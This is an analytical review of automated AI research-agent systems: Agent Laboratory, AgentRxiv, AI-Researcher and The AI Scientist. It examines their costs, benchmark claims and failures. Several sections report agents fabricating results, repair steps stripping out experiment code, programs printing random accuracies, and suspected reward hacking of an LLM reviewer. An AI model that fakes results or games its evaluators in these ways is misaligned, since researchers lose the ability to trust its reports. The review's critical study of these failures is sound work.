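| Significance (of 4) | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Contribution (of 4) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Overall (of 10) | 3.8 | 4.5 | 4.25 |

In this comparison, the average gain in quality shrinks to about 0.45 and the gain in soundness grows to about 0.7. The overall gain stays at 0.58, and significance and contribution still barely change. The main pattern holds, but there are too few ratings for the exact sizes to mean much.

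Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that the co-pilots put more effort into presentation than into improving the experimental results. This fits poorly with their own numbers, in which quality and soundness improved most. A likelier explanation is that notes can fix a plan or a misleading sentence but can't give the lab more computing power. A ten-minute experiment on a laptop will rarely matter much to other researchers, even with good supervision.

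The co-pilots rated their own papers lower than the outsiders did. They gave them 4.13 overall and 2.13 for quality, compared with the outsiders' 2.75 for quality. They rated the experiments 2.38 out of 5, below the 3.2 that the PhD students had given the experiments in o1-mini's autonomous papers. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the difficulty of getting the agents to do exactly what the researcher had in mind. This is plausible, because someone who asked for a particular experiment can see where the agents did something else, which an outsider reading only the finished paper could miss. The two groups may also have had different standards.

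Users rated Agent Laboratory as a tool, giving it 4.0 out of 5 for ease of use, 3.75 for likelihood of using it again, 3.63 for enjoyment and 3.5 for usefulness in research. They found it easier to use on the preset questions but more useful on their own topics. They asked for a graphical interface, better ways to inspect intermediate results, more figures and a better literature review.

The survey asked participants how likely they were to use the lab again, and the average answer fell just short of "likely". It did not measure whether they had decided to continue using the lab, though the January 2025 paper says most had. The January abstract also says that human feedback "significantly improves" the research, but the paper reports no significance test. Schmidgall and colleagues dropped the word "significantly" from the abstract of the published version.

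### What a paper costs

A complete run with gpt-4o cost $2.33 and took about 19 minutes. These are the average costs for each stage.

| Stage | gpt-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review | $0.12 | $0.16 | $0.31 |
| Plan formulation | $0.03 | $0.22 | $0.04 |
| Data preparation | $0.09 | $3.03 | $0.30 |
| Running experiments | $0.18 | $1.05 | $2.59 |
| Results interpretation | $0.16 | $0.40 | $0.21 |
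| Report writing | $1.73 | $2.58 | $9.58 |
| Report refinement | $0.02 | $0.07 | $0.09 |
| Whole run | $2.33 | $7.51 | $13.10 |
| Time for whole run | 19 minutes | 60 minutes | 103 minutes |

With gpt-4o and o1-preview, nearly three quarters of the money went on writing the report. With gpt-4o, the report cost almost ten times as much as the experiments. Each revision is expensive because paper-solver's prompt is so long. With o1-mini, data preparation was instead the most expensive stage. That model also failed at data preparation more often than the others, so the money may have gone on repeated attempts to fix its code.

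Planning took less than a minute with every model, which is a surprisingly small share of the effort given that the lab's final result depends on choosing the right experiment. A user could have the agents draft ten plans and pick the best without adding much time.

The abstract advertises an 84% decrease in research expenses. The comparison is between Agent Laboratory on gpt-4o and The AI Scientist, which cost around $15 per paper:

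$$1 - \frac{2.33}{15} \approx 0.84$$

The 84% saving falls to 50% with o1-mini and 13% with o1-preview. The abstract reports both the 84% saving and that o1-preview produced the best research, but no single version of the lab achieved both. The two systems also do different jobs, since The AI Scientist has to come up with the idea as well. The figures cover only payments for the models, not the researcher's time, which is likely to be the largest expense in co-pilot mode.

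### How often a run gets through every stage

Schmidgall and colleagues report success rates of 94.3% for gpt-4o, 92.8% for o1-mini and 95.7% for o1-preview "for the entire workflow". Most readers would take this to mean that about 19 runs in 20 finish without trouble. In fact, each figure is the average of seven stage-by-stage success rates, five of which are 100% for every model. The failures are all in two stages:

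| | gpt-4o | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Data preparation | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Other five stages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of seven stages (as reported) | 94.3% | 92.8% | 95.7% |
| Product of seven stages | 60% | 56% | 72% |

A run has to get through all the stages, so averaging them is the wrong calculation. If $p_i$ is the success rate of stage $i$ and the stages fail independently, the chance of a run in which no stage fails is

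$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_7$$

For o1-mini, assuming that stages fail independently, 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of runs would have no failed stage. The assumption makes little difference here. With gpt-4o, only one stage ever failed, so the figure is 60% with or without it. If the rates for the other two models cover the same set of runs, the figure must be between 50% and 70% for o1-mini and between 70% and 80% for o1-preview. So between a fifth and a half of runs hit a failed stage, depending on the model.

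Most of these failures cost little. The literature review comes first and costs at most 31 cents, so a user can start again if it fails. A failure in o1-mini's data preparation wastes a few dollars.

The rates are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't give the number of runs or define success. All the rates are multiples of 10%, which would fit ten runs per model. On the project's website, Schmidgall and colleagues give different totals, 98.5% for gpt-4o and 95.7% for both o1 models.

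A stage seems to count as successful as long as it finishes and passes something on. The experiment stage succeeded every time with all three models, yet the same paper lists experiments in which every method scored 0% among its common failures.

### Ten Kaggle contests

The final experiment tested mle-solver by itself on 10 of the 75 contests in MLE-bench. These were all the low-complexity contests that use text or tables. The experiment compared mle-solver with three other programs: AIDE; OpenHands, a general coding agent; and MLAB, an agent from an older set of machine-learning tests.

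| Program | Backend model | Medals | Contests above the human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| mle-solver | Not stated | 2 gold, 1 silver, 1 bronze | 6 of 10 |
| AIDE | o1-preview | 1 gold, 1 bronze | 5 of 10 |
| OpenHands | gpt-4o | 2 gold | 2 of 10 |
| MLAB | gpt-4o | None | 0 of 10 |

Based on these results, the abstract says that the lab's code can achieve "state-of-the-art performance compared to existing methods". The claim has some support. mle-solver won twice as many medals as AIDE with o1-preview, the strongest set-up in the original MLE-bench tests of October 2024. It also submitted a valid solution to every contest within two hours, while MLE-bench normally allows 24.

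The programs weren't compared under equal conditions, though. OpenHands and MLAB ran on gpt-4o, a weaker model than AIDE's, and without knowing which model mle-solver used, readers can't tell how much of its performance came from the program and how much from the model. Mle-solver also received "distilled knowledge from Kaggle notebooks", in which contestants publish their code and explain what worked. Schmidgall and colleagues mention no such help for the other programs.

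The other programs often failed to submit anything valid, and the published averages exclude those attempts, which makes the programs look better. But averaging the remaining scores may have made them look worse. In a contest to predict taxi fares in New York, AIDE's average error was 10,790, while the median human team's was about 3.6. One or two disastrous runs could produce an average that high even if all the others were good. Under MLE-bench's usual measure, a disastrous run counts as only one failed attempt, however large its error.

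The lead also looks smaller in the raw scores, where AIDE and mle-solver each did better in five of the ten contests. In a contest to convert written Russian into its spoken form, the median human team scored 0.975, AIDE scored 0.920 and mle-solver scored zero.

The most important limitation for Agent Laboratory is that the contests tested a different version of mle-solver from the one that does the research. The contest version set aside a fifth of the training data and chose between programs by measuring their performance on it, instead of asking a language model to score them. The contest results are therefore not evidence that the language model can recognise a good experiment.

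mle-solver appears to have been competitive with the best agents of late 2024 on simple contests when it had expert tips and a clear target. By 2026, agents scored well above that level on MLE-bench.

### What went wrong

Schmidgall and colleagues are open about the lab's faults and list the most common ones. Several of them stop a run or waste its time:

- In the literature review, all three models tended to repeat the SUMMARY command until they ran out of steps, which ended the run.
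- Full papers, or long printouts from the code, could exceed the amount of text that a model can take in.
- Mle-solver edited the first line of the program more than any other. As a result, complete rewrites ran successfully more often than edits.
- Mle-solver often wrote Python's exit command into its experiments. This shut down the whole lab, and the developers had to find and remove the command by hand.
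- Paper-solver sometimes needed up to 100 searches to find a single paper. This is the reason for the limit of five, which can leave a section without any related work to cite.

Mle-solver also ran system commands on the host computer. The developers saw no harm from this, but they recommend safeguards. An agent that can run such commands could delete files or change other programs, so it is safer to run Agent Laboratory on an isolated machine.

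Other faults don't stop the run, so they end up in the paper. Sometimes every method in an experiment scored 0%, and mle-solver ran out of steps before correcting the problem, even though its prompt included an instruction not to let this happen. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options would score about 25%, so a score of zero almost certainly means the code is marking the answers wrongly. For example, it might compare the full reply "The answer is B" with the single letter "B". In an experiment on word order, the paper could then report that order makes no difference, because both versions of the test scored the same.

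The lab's reports also contained invented results. In the paper's example, a gpt-4o report on pixel noise says that tuning the training settings "played a crucial role" and lists a learning rate of 0.001, a batch size of 32 and 50 rounds of training, none of which was used. It also says that the number of "reasoning steps" varied from 5 to 10 with the complexity of the query, which makes no sense for an image-recognition program and seems to belong to a paper on a different subject.

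Schmidgall and colleagues say such inventions are uncommon but more frequent with weaker models, such as gpt-4o. They give no count and do not describe a systematic comparison of the 15 papers with the experiment logs, so the real rate could be higher. Their example is easy to catch because part of it is nonsense. A plausible accuracy figure in a table would be much harder to notice, and the LLM reviewer would be little help, since it gave its highest average score to the papers by gpt-4o.

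## AgentRxiv: agent laboratories that read each other's papers

Agent Laboratory keeps no record of a project once it is finished. If a user runs it 40 times on the same topic, the PhD agent in the last run has no access to the first 39 reports. Schmidgall and Moor tried to fix this in *AgentRxiv* (2025) with a shared server. Copies of Agent Laboratory upload their papers to it and can search it when they review the literature. The work appeared in March 2025, two months after the first paper on Agent Laboratory.

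### How the server works

The server imitates arXiv but runs as a small program on the user's own computer. When a laboratory finishes a paper, the program copies the PDF into a shared folder and extracts the text. Every other laboratory can then find the paper.

The search compares meanings rather than keywords. A small language model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The server computes a vector $u$ for the agent's query and a vector $v$ for each paper, and ranks the papers by cosine similarity:

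$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common. A paper's quality does not affect its ranking.

In the code that Schmidgall and colleagues released, gpt-4o mini writes a five-sentence summary of each top result. The PhD agent sees these summaries next to abstracts from arXiv and handles both kinds of paper the same way. The code labels every result with the current date instead of the upload date, so the agent can't tell an early paper from a late one.

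The roles inside each laboratory stay the same, and no laboratory has a speciality or directs the others.

### Forty papers on one set of problems

The laboratories worked on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with known answers. Their agents ran on o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025. The agents had to raise the score of a weaker model, gpt-4o mini, by changing how they prompted it. People gave them the general direction "Improve accuracy on MATH-500 using reasoning and prompt engineering" and left them to invent the methods, although the sample settings in the code also include the score to beat and an instruction to plan just one experiment.

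When simply asked the questions, gpt-4o mini got 70.2% right. Telling it to reason step by step gave about 71%. One laboratory then wrote 40 papers in a row, with access to its own earlier ones. These are some of the methods that set a new record along the way:

| Method | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Context-Aware Recursive Uncertainty Calibration | 71.4% |
| Dual-Rebuttal CoT Voting | 72.2% |
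| Meta-Mirror Prompting | 72.8% |
| Dual-Role Divergence Prompting | 74.0% |
| Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Verification | 74.6% |
| Simultaneous Divergence Averaging | 78.2% |

The total gain is 8 points, or 40 more problems solved. (The abstract gives it as 11.4%, which is the gain divided by the starting score.)

Schmidgall and Moor then repeated the procedure with agents that could still search arXiv but had no access to earlier agent papers. Their best accuracy levelled off at 73.4% to 73.8% after about ten papers.

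Agents with access to AgentRxiv occasionally refined an earlier technique into a sequel, such as Meta-Mirror Prompting 2. Schmidgall and Moor say that the agents built on earlier work without explicit prompting. However, the planning prompt in the released code instructs the PhD agent to "expand and build on these works", meaning the papers in its literature review. The experiment therefore shows only that agents can follow this instruction to good effect.

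In the released code, a laboratory running alone never uses the server, whatever its settings. Anyone repeating the experiment can instead start a "parallel" run with one laboratory, which does use it.

### Simultaneous Divergence Averaging

The best method from the 40 papers, Simultaneous Divergence Averaging (SDA), asks the model to solve each problem twice and then decides which solution to trust. It relies on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The appendix describes these steps:

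1. At a low temperature, the model answers as a "Precise Solver", writing out its reasoning.
2. At a high temperature, it answers again as a "Creative Evaluator".
3. The program extracts a final answer and confidence scores from each response.
4. It turns both full responses into vectors and computes their cosine similarity.
5. If the similarity reaches a threshold, the program takes the answer with the higher confidence.
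6. If not, a further prompt asks the model to reconcile the two responses, and the program takes the result.

With answers $a_1$ and $a_2$, confidences $c_1$ and $c_2$, similarity $s$ and threshold $\tau$, the rule is:

$$
a =
\begin{cases}
a_1 & \text{if } s \ge \tau \text{ and } c_1 \ge c_2 \\
a_2 & \text{if } s \ge \tau \text{ and } c_1 < c_2 \\
\text{the reconciled answer} & \text{if } s < \tau
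\end{cases}
$$

Despite its name, SDA doesn't average the answers. It also measures agreement oddly, by comparing the full responses instead of the final answers. Two solutions can share nearly all their wording but end in 12 and 14 because of one arithmetic slip. SDA could treat these as agreeing and not prompt the model to reassess them. It could also trigger an unnecessary reassessment when two correct solutions take different routes.

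The threshold is "dynamically calibrated", but Schmidgall and Moor don't explain how, or on which problems. If they tuned it on the 500 test problems, that would raise the score on those problems in particular.

SDA closely resembles self-consistency, a 2023 method in which a model solves a problem many times and the most common answer is chosen. SDA has only two answers, which can't produce a majority unless they match, so it uses confidence to choose between them. Using confidence this way also has a precedent in Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency, one of the methods Schmidgall and Moor found when they used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to look for similar work. They also ran the abstracts of the best papers through three plagiarism checkers, which found nothing, but such checkers look for copied wording, and the concern here is copied ideas. After reading the papers themselves, Schmidgall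 and Moor concluded that the better methods were mostly variations on existing ones, though they still consider SDA potentially novel.

A more practical concern is that SDA calls the model two or three times per problem, while both baselines call it once. Work on self-consistency had already shown that solving a problem several times usually helps, so the obvious baseline is self-consistency with three attempts per problem. The paper doesn't report that test. If self-consistency also scored 78%, SDA would be more complicated than an existing method and no better.

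### How much of the gain is luck?

The laboratory tried its methods on the 500 test problems, and Schmidgall and Moor then reported the best score on those same problems. Machine-learning researchers call this selection on the test set. It inflates the result because the method with the best score is likely to have been lucky as well as good. The released settings make this selection part of the agents' task, which is to maximize accuracy on the test questions. MATH-500 is a sample from a collection of 12,500 problems, so the agents could have avoided this by choosing a method on other problems and using the 500 once, at the end.

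The possible size of the effect depends on the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the method's true accuracy. For an accuracy of $p$ on $n$ problems, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.702 \times 0.298}{500}} \approx 0.020$$

or about 2 points. Now suppose that all 40 methods were really no better than asking the question directly. Some would beat 70.2% by chance. If the errors were independent, the best of the 40 would on average come out 2.16 standard errors above the true accuracy, at about 74.6%.

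This calculation exaggerates the effect of luck. All the methods faced the same problems, so they shared part of the error, and a large percentage of the experiments scored close to 0% because of bugs, so they had no chance of getting the top score. The calculation is still a useful benchmark. The laboratory without access to earlier papers peaked below 74.6%, so it may not have found any real improvement. SDA's 78.2% is well above that level, so luck is unlikely to explain its whole gain, although its true accuracy is probably somewhat lower.

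The paper's main claim is that access to earlier work helps, and selection weakens this claim less because Schmidgall and Moor picked the best result in both conditions. With access, they did the main run and three more, which averaged 77.4%, so the first was not a fluke. Without access, they give the two plateau figures but not the number of runs. The project's website describes a plateau "at around 73.4–73.8%", which could mean two runs or the range of one. The gap of about 4 points is probably real, since under the same rough assumptions the best of 40 scores varies by only about 1 point from run to run. A few more runs without access would make this much more certain.

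But part of the gap could still come from fitting the test set. When a method happens to suit these 500 problems, a laboratory with access can read about it and refine it in later papers, while a laboratory without access has to start again each time.

It is also doubtful that the experiment compares collaboration with isolation, though it does show that memory beats no memory. Human researchers who never read anyone else's papers still remember their own, but without the server Agent Laboratory keeps nothing from one paper to the next. Its 40 papers are then 40 separate first attempts, and the best result so far naturally rises quickly and then flattens. A plain list of earlier methods and their scores might have worked just as well as a library of papers, and would have been much less text to read.

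### SDA on other tests and models

Other tests give better evidence about SDA, because the agents didn't use them to choose it. Schmidgall and Moor tried it on medical licensing questions (MedQA), questions from 14 academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). They tested it with gpt-4o mini, then compared averages across five models: gpt-4o mini, gpt-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

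| Test | gpt-4o mini, asked directly | gpt-4o mini, SDA | Five models, asked directly | Five models, SDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 70.2% | 78.2% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| MedQA | 74.9% | 81.6% | 79.6% | 85.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 63.1% | 70.8% | 74.0% | 77.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.4% | 38.9% | 52.2% | 51.6% |

The gains on MedQA and MMLU-Pro are substantial, and selection can't explain them. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so gpt-4o mini's gain there amounts to five questions. Neither that gain nor the small average loss across the five models is very informative.

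The MATH-500 result is the most surprising. SDA came out of work on this test, yet the five models gained only 1 point on average. If gpt-4o mini still gained 8 points, the other four must have lost an average of about three quarters of a point.

That calculation may not be safe, because gpt-4o mini's results differ between the two experiments. In the first, the average of its four scores rises by 6.2 points, from about 61%. In the five-model comparison, its average rises by 3.8 points, from 64.5%. Schmidgall and Moor don't explain the difference. Either way, users of other models should expect less than the headline gain. Schmidgall and Moor left out reasoning models, partly because some don't let users set the temperature.

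### Three laboratories at once

In the last experiment, three identical laboratories worked on MATH-500 at the same time and could read one another's papers as soon as they appeared. Each laboratory wrote 40 papers. Their best method reached 79.8%, compared with 78.2% for the single laboratory's.

The three laboratories cost $279.60 together, and the single one cost $92.00. (Both come to about $2.30 per paper, which seems inconsistent with the average of $3.11 that Schmidgall and Moor also report.) For three times the money, the three laboratories scored 1.6 points higher, which is eight more problems. In the luck calculation above, having 120 attempts instead of 40 would add about 0.8 points even if no laboratory read another's work.

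A fairer comparison is between laboratories that each wrote 40 papers. The three parallel ones averaged 78.7%, and the three additional single runs averaged 77.4%. With so few runs, the 1.3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The parallel laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23, but it isn't clear whether "seven" counts all the papers or those of each laboratory. If each wrote seven, the group produced about 21 papers, almost as many as the single laboratory. Working in parallel would then have shortened the wait, but the same amount of research would have produced about the same progress. The laboratories also duplicated some work, since nothing stopped two of them from trying the same idea at once.

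### Repairs that remove the experiment

Schmidgall and Moor call fabricated results arguably the most common challenge in developing AgentRxiv. They trace part of the problem to a conflict between two parts of mle-solver. One is meant to write a program that follows the research plan, and the other is meant to remove the errors that make programs crash.

In the released code, the repair tool receives the program and the error message, but not the plan. Its instructions are to keep the program as close to the original as possible, but its input doesn't identify which lines are essential to the experiment. Suppose a program for SDA crashes when it requests the second solution. A good repair would fix that request, but it would be easier to replace it with a copy of the first solution. The program would then run and print an accuracy, and the report would describe a method that nobody had tested.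 Schmidgall and Moor saw similar repairs, where the tool erased core parts of the code or replaced them with placeholders.

Some programs went further and printed realistic progress messages with no research code behind them. They used random numbers to produce a record accuracy. Mle-solver's instruction to avoid 0% accuracy may add to the pressure to fake results, since a fake result satisfies it as well as a working method does.

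This is worse than the invented training settings in Agent Laboratory's report on pixel noise, which a person could catch by comparing the report with the program's output. Here the output itself may be false and the report may copy it faithfully, so only someone who reads the code can tell.

When mle-solver ran out of steps with a broken program, the agents generally wrote in their report that the method had not been properly tested. But some reports contained plausible numbers that matched neither the code nor its output.

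People therefore checked the code and output behind each accuracy score before Schmidgall and Moor reported it. This makes the published scores much more trustworthy than the agents' own papers. But the $92.00 leaves out this checking, which may have been the most expensive part of the work. They don't say how long it took or how many papers failed, so the rate of fabrication is unknown. Checking by hand can also miss problems. Schmidgall and Moor cite *The AI CUDA Engineer*, a system for writing graphics-processor code, which got past its automatic checks through a memory exploit that its developers initially missed.

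### Plans that no one can revise

The repair tool is especially harmful when the plan was impossible from the start. Schmidgall and Moor describe planning agents that set the temperature of o1, o1-mini or o3-mini, overlooking that OpenAI's interface doesn't allow this. The program crashes, the repair tool removes the temperature setting, and the program runs. For a method like SDA, this would leave a Precise Solver and a Creative Evaluator that differ only in their prompts.

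By this point, the engineer agent has evidence that the plan can't work, but it can't send the plan back to the postdoc. The pipeline moves on, and the paper reports temperature sampling that never took place because it was in the plan. The division into roles contributes to the false report, since the agents that can change the plan never receive the error message. Schmidgall and Moor recommend allowing changes to the plan during the experiments. They also expect more mle-solver steps to help, since each laboratory had only three to get its program right.

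The literature review failed much less often with o3-mini, a stronger model, than with the models of 2024. But mle-solver still wrote Python's exit command into its programs and ran system commands, mostly to install missing software.

### Rewarding papers for high scores

Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the LLM reviewer makes fabrication more likely. Paper-solver keeps the draft with the best review, and a draft that reports a made-up accuracy of 79% will probably get a better review than one that reports that the method crashed. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

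The explanation is plausible, but Schmidgall and Moor present it as speculation, and the settings give some reason to doubt that selection among drafts had much effect. Paper-solver made only one round of improvements, in which the reviewer chose between two or three edited versions of the same draft. The prompt's instruction to maximise the review score may matter more, because it could influence every sentence the model writes, even though the same prompt forbids invented results. To test whether selection matters, one could choose drafts at random in half the runs and compare the number of fabricated results in each half.

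A shared server could extend the problem from drafts to whole papers. A PhD agent looking for a way to beat 74% will probably prefer a paper that reports 79% to one that reports 71%, whether or not the 79% is real. The released code uploads every finished paper without checking it, and Schmidgall and Moor don't mention removing the false ones. They checked the results they published, which kept invented numbers out, but later agents may still have read those numbers on the server. The harm is limited in this experiment because each laboratory tests its own method, so a false score can waste a laboratory's effort but can't raise its verified accuracy. False scores would do more harm in a field where researchers cite earlier results without repeating them.

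Later servers try to control quality. *aiXiv* (2025) proposes one that adds reviewers' critiques and tracks the quality of papers as agents revise them. *AiraXiv* (2026) lists aiXiv and AgentRxiv among the preprint platforms for AI-generated research. Critiques of the text alone would not have caught the programs that used random numbers as their accuracy scores. To catch those, a server would need to collect each paper's code, inspect it and rerun it.

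## AI-Researcher and The AI Scientist: two other ways to divide the work

Agent Laboratory loses information when one agent hands work to another. For example, its engineer agents get only summaries of the papers. AI-Researcher and The AI Scientist also go from literature to finished paper, but they divide the work differently. AI-Researcher still has a mentor agent and a student agent, but gives them much more detailed notes. The AI Scientist divides the work by stage and has few separate agent roles.

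### Tying each formula to code

*AI-Researcher*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, describes a system built by Tang, Xia and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong. The user supplies 10 to 15 reference papers and, optionally, an idea. A first agent finds at least five related code repositories, preferring recent, popular and well-documented ones. It then downloads the matching papers from arXiv in LaTeX, a format that lets a program read the formulas.

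Two resource analysts break the idea into small concepts. For each concept, one looks for the formula in the papers and the other looks for the code that carries it out. Vector quantisation, one of the four fields in the team's tests, makes a simple example. It replaces a list of numbers $z$ with the closest entry in a stored table $e_1, e_2, \dots$, so the paper analyst would find something like

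$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert z - e_j \rVert$$

which means "choose the entry $e_k$ at the smallest distance from $z$". The code analyst would find the lines that compute those distances. It might also find a workaround that the formula doesn't mention. A tiny change in $z$ usually leaves the choice of entry the same, so ordinary training gets no signal about how to improve $z$, and any working program has to get around this. In Agent Laboratory, the engineer agent would have to remember the workaround or invent one.

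The formulas and code go into a research report, which a planning agent turns into a plan for training and testing. If the user doesn't supply an idea, another agent proposes five directions and develops the one it ranks highest for novelty, soundness and potential impact.

Tang and colleagues say that matching formulas to code greatly reduces hallucination. That is plausible, but they did not test it by running the system without its analysts. Their experiments vary the task, the backend model and the judges, but not the team of agents.

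### A student who codes and a mentor who reads the code

The Code Agent writes the program and the Advisor Agent reviews it. Tang and colleagues compare the two to a student and a supervisor. The Code Agent starts with a prototype that trains on a small part of the data or for only one or two passes. The Advisor compares the code with the analysts' concepts one by one and writes a list of changes. Once a prototype works and includes those changes, the Code Agent runs the full experiment. The Advisor then reads the results and can ask for more experiments. If repeated repairs fail, the system marks the idea as unfeasible.

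The roles here differ more than those of Agent Laboratory's postdoc and PhD student, who read the same material under nearly the same instructions. The Advisor has a separate job and a standard to check work against. It can also send work back after seeing results, which Agent Laboratory's interpreters cannot do.

A Documentation Agent then writes the paper. It builds an outline from templates for the field, fills in the sections while trying to keep them consistent, and goes through a checklist of common mistakes and omissions. Its material includes the code, the execution logs and the other agents' reasoning, so it could in principle trace every number to a run, but it applies the checklist to its own writing.

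### Complete, but often incorrect

Tang and colleagues built a test called Scientist-Bench from 22 published papers in four fields: diffusion models (which generate images by removing noise), vector quantisation, neural networks for graphs, and recommender systems. In the guided version, the system receives the core idea of a published paper, some of its references and the datasets. In the open-ended version, the system has to find its own idea.

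With Claude models, AI-Researcher completed 93.8% of its programs. This figure overstates its success, because the agents themselves decide whether they have solved the task. In one case, a GPT-4o model reported that it had built a diffusion-based image generator, but the program was an ordinary image transformer with no diffusion.

Correctness is the more informative measure. An Advisor agent lists the faults in the code, and a judge agent turns the list into a score from 1 to 5. The average was 2.65, which Tang and colleagues describe as "exceeding the median threshold", although the midpoint of the scale is 3. Code for vector quantisation tasks scored 3.22, and code for recommender systems scored 2.20. On a smaller set of tasks, the Claude models scored 2.75 and the GPT-4o models scored 1.0, the lowest possible score.

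Five language models also judged the papers, comparing each AI-written paper with a human one on the same subject and rating the difference. All five rated the human papers higher on average, but they disagreed on how many AI papers were of comparable quality. GPT-4o rated 18 of the 22 as comparable, while o3-mini and Claude 3.5 each rated only three that way. Tang and colleagues conclude that the system approaches the quality of top human research, but that conclusion depends mostly on which judge one believes.

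The judges also seem to have missed bad code. The team compared papers produced with GPT-4o and with Claude 3.5 on seven problems, and each judge's average ratings for the two sets differed by at most a quarter of a point. The code behind those papers probably differed far more, based on the correctness scores.

Tang and colleagues were surprised that the system did better on open-ended tasks, and suggest that instructions may limit its creativity. The mix of research fields explains part of the gap. The percentages for the open-ended tasks are consistent with six papers (the text mentions five), three of which are about recommender systems. Most of the judges rated that field favorably on the guided tasks. The middle column below shows the guided results adjusted to the same mix of fields as the open-ended ones.

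| Judge | Guided: comparable papers | Guided, with the open-ended mix of fields | Open-ended: comparable papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 88% | 100% |
| o1-mini | 55% | 70% | 67% |
| o3-mini | 14% | 11% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | 14% | 23% | 67% |
| Claude 3.7 | 23% | 37% | 50% |

For o1-mini the advantage disappears, and for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 it shrinks by about a third or more. The other two judges still rate the open-ended papers higher, though on only six tasks. The comparison is also harder in the guided version, where each AI paper is judged against the paper that supplied its idea. However, average code correctness on a subset of the tasks fell from 2.5 in the guided version to 2.25 in the open-ended one.

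### The AI Scientist starts from a working program

Sakana AI and its partners built two versions of The AI Scientist before The Agentic Scientist, and Lu and colleagues describe both in a 2026 *Nature* paper. Both versions work in four phases: finding an idea, running experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it. The academic titles in the prompts don't determine who does what. The prompt for ideas, for instance, addresses the model as an "ambitious AI PhD student", but no other agent responds as a professor or postdoc.

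In the template-based mode, people write a short program that runs a standard experiment, such as training a small language model on Shakespeare. The system proposes variations on it and rates each from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then searches the literature for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that someone has already tried.

Suppose the surviving idea is to shrink the training steps over time. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, edits the template and runs up to five experiments in sequence, each limited to two hours. If the program crashes, the system returns the error to Aider, which can try again up to four times. After each experiment, the system writes notes in a journal. Aider later uses these notes and the plots to fill in a blank conference paper section by section.

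The template already loads the data, trains the model and measures the result correctly, and it comes with baseline results, so the system avoids many basic mistakes. But using a template means that people have chosen the subject and the measure of success, and the system can study only what a modified template can test.

### A tree of experiments

The later, template-free mode writes its own code from scratch. A manager program takes the experiments through four stages:

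| Stage | Purpose | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary investigation | Get a basic version working | A program runs without errors |
| Tuning | Adjust settings such as the size of the training steps | Training is stable and the program works on at least two datasets |
| Research agenda | Test the main idea | The computing budget for the stage runs out |
| Ablation | Remove parts of the method to see which ones matter | The computing budget for the stage runs out |

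(The supplement gives a different rule for the second stage, which ends when the program beats a baseline on measures that a language model chose.)

Each stage searches through a tree of experiments. Each node contains a plan, a program and its results. Claude Sonnet 4 writes the program, which has up to an hour to run. If it crashes, the system labels the node as buggy. If it finishes, the system plots the results and GPT-4o inspects the plots. A missing legend or a misleading axis also makes the node buggy.

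The system then picks several nodes and expands them in parallel. Sometimes it chooses a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise, GPT-4o chooses a promising working node based on its scores, training curves and plots, and Claude writes an improved version. At the end of the stage, a language model selects the best node as the starting point for the next stage.

This search is much wider than that of Agent Laboratory's mle-solver, which kept at most two programs and took three steps. The system also has replication nodes, which rerun an experiment from different random starting points so that the paper can report an average and a spread. Agent Laboratory's prompts contain no instruction to do this. But a language model still decides which experiment is best, and it could choose one with good-looking curves produced by a broken measurement.

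The work here is divided mainly among different models. OpenAI's o3 proposes ideas and criticises code, Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, GPT-4o looks at figures and o4-mini reviews. Lu and colleagues chose the model for each job through small pilot runs.

### Three papers at a workshop

To test the template-free version, Lu and colleagues sent three of its papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop on disappointing results in deep learning. The organisers of the conference and the workshop had agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

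Only one of the three papers passed review. Its reviewers gave it 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. It reported a negative result, which the workshop had invited. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had agreed to do with any of the three.

Here people reviewed the work without knowing who had written it, so the scores are better evidence of quality than anything Agent Laboratory or AI-Researcher had produced. The bar was low, though. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% for the main ICLR conference. If three average submissions each have an independent 70% chance, the probability that at least one gets in is

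$$1 - 0.3^3 \approx 0.97$$

and the expected number is about two. One acceptance out of three is therefore slightly worse than average, although three papers are too few to tell. Lu and colleagues reviewed the papers themselves and reached a similar verdict: one was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference.

People also chose which papers to submit. They picked the most promising outputs at each stage, then selected papers that suited the workshop, had the right format and had code that correctly implemented the idea. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would have written the same papers, along with others, at a higher total cost, but somebody would still have had to find the good ones. The researchers changed nothing in the papers. The workshop's reviewers judged the text, so the assurance that it matched the code came from the researchers,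 who had read both.

### Better models and more compute

Lu and colleagues ran the system with a range of older and newer models and had their LLM reviewer score the papers. Papers from newer models scored higher (p < 0.00001). Scores also rose when the tree search explored more nodes. With recent models, the average paper scored close to the borderline for workshop acceptance.

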